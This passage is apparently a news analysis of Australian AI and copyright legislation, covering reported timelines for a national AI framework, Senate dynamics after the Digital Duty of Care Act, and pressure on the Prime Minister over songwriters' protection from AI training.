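The government has not published a date for a copyright bill, and the reported dates are for other legislation. In October, UA.News reported that ministers aimed to introduce national standards for data centres and advanced AI models by the end of 2026, with Parliament expected to pass them in early 2027. By 30 November, NITV was reporting a promise to legislate a national AI framework in 2027. The committee's recommendations will inform that work and may lead to copyright reform, but NITV expected creators to wait months for clarity. The laws on Indigenous Cultural and Intellectual Property have no timetable either.

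Parliament finished its year in late November by passing the Digital Duty of Care Act, which requires large online platforms to prevent foreseeable harm. Labor passed it through the Senate with the Greens' support, against the Coalition's opposition. According to HeadTopics' *Australia Passes Digital Duty of Care Bill With Greens Support*, the Greens supported three of the four major bills in the final stretch. Labor could therefore work with either the Greens or the Coalition on a copyright bill as well. A deal with the Coalition would probably centre on payment and investment, while the Greens would be more likely to demand permission. A deal with the Greens would be better for publishers, and Hanson-Young, the senator who condemned the slides, negotiated the online safety deal for the party.

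The government may also be slow to respond. It took about 16 months to answer the 2024 Senate report, and the same delay this time would put its reply in March 2028, shortly before the next election is due. However, ministers acted on the committee's safety advice within a month. Until Parliament changes the law, a company that wants to train a commercial model on songs in Australia still needs permission, so delay harms publishers less than it harms developers.

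Albanese faced renewed pressure in the first week of December to explain the government's position. By then the Daily Mail had joined the campaign. He had still not said whether songwriters who took no action would be protected.
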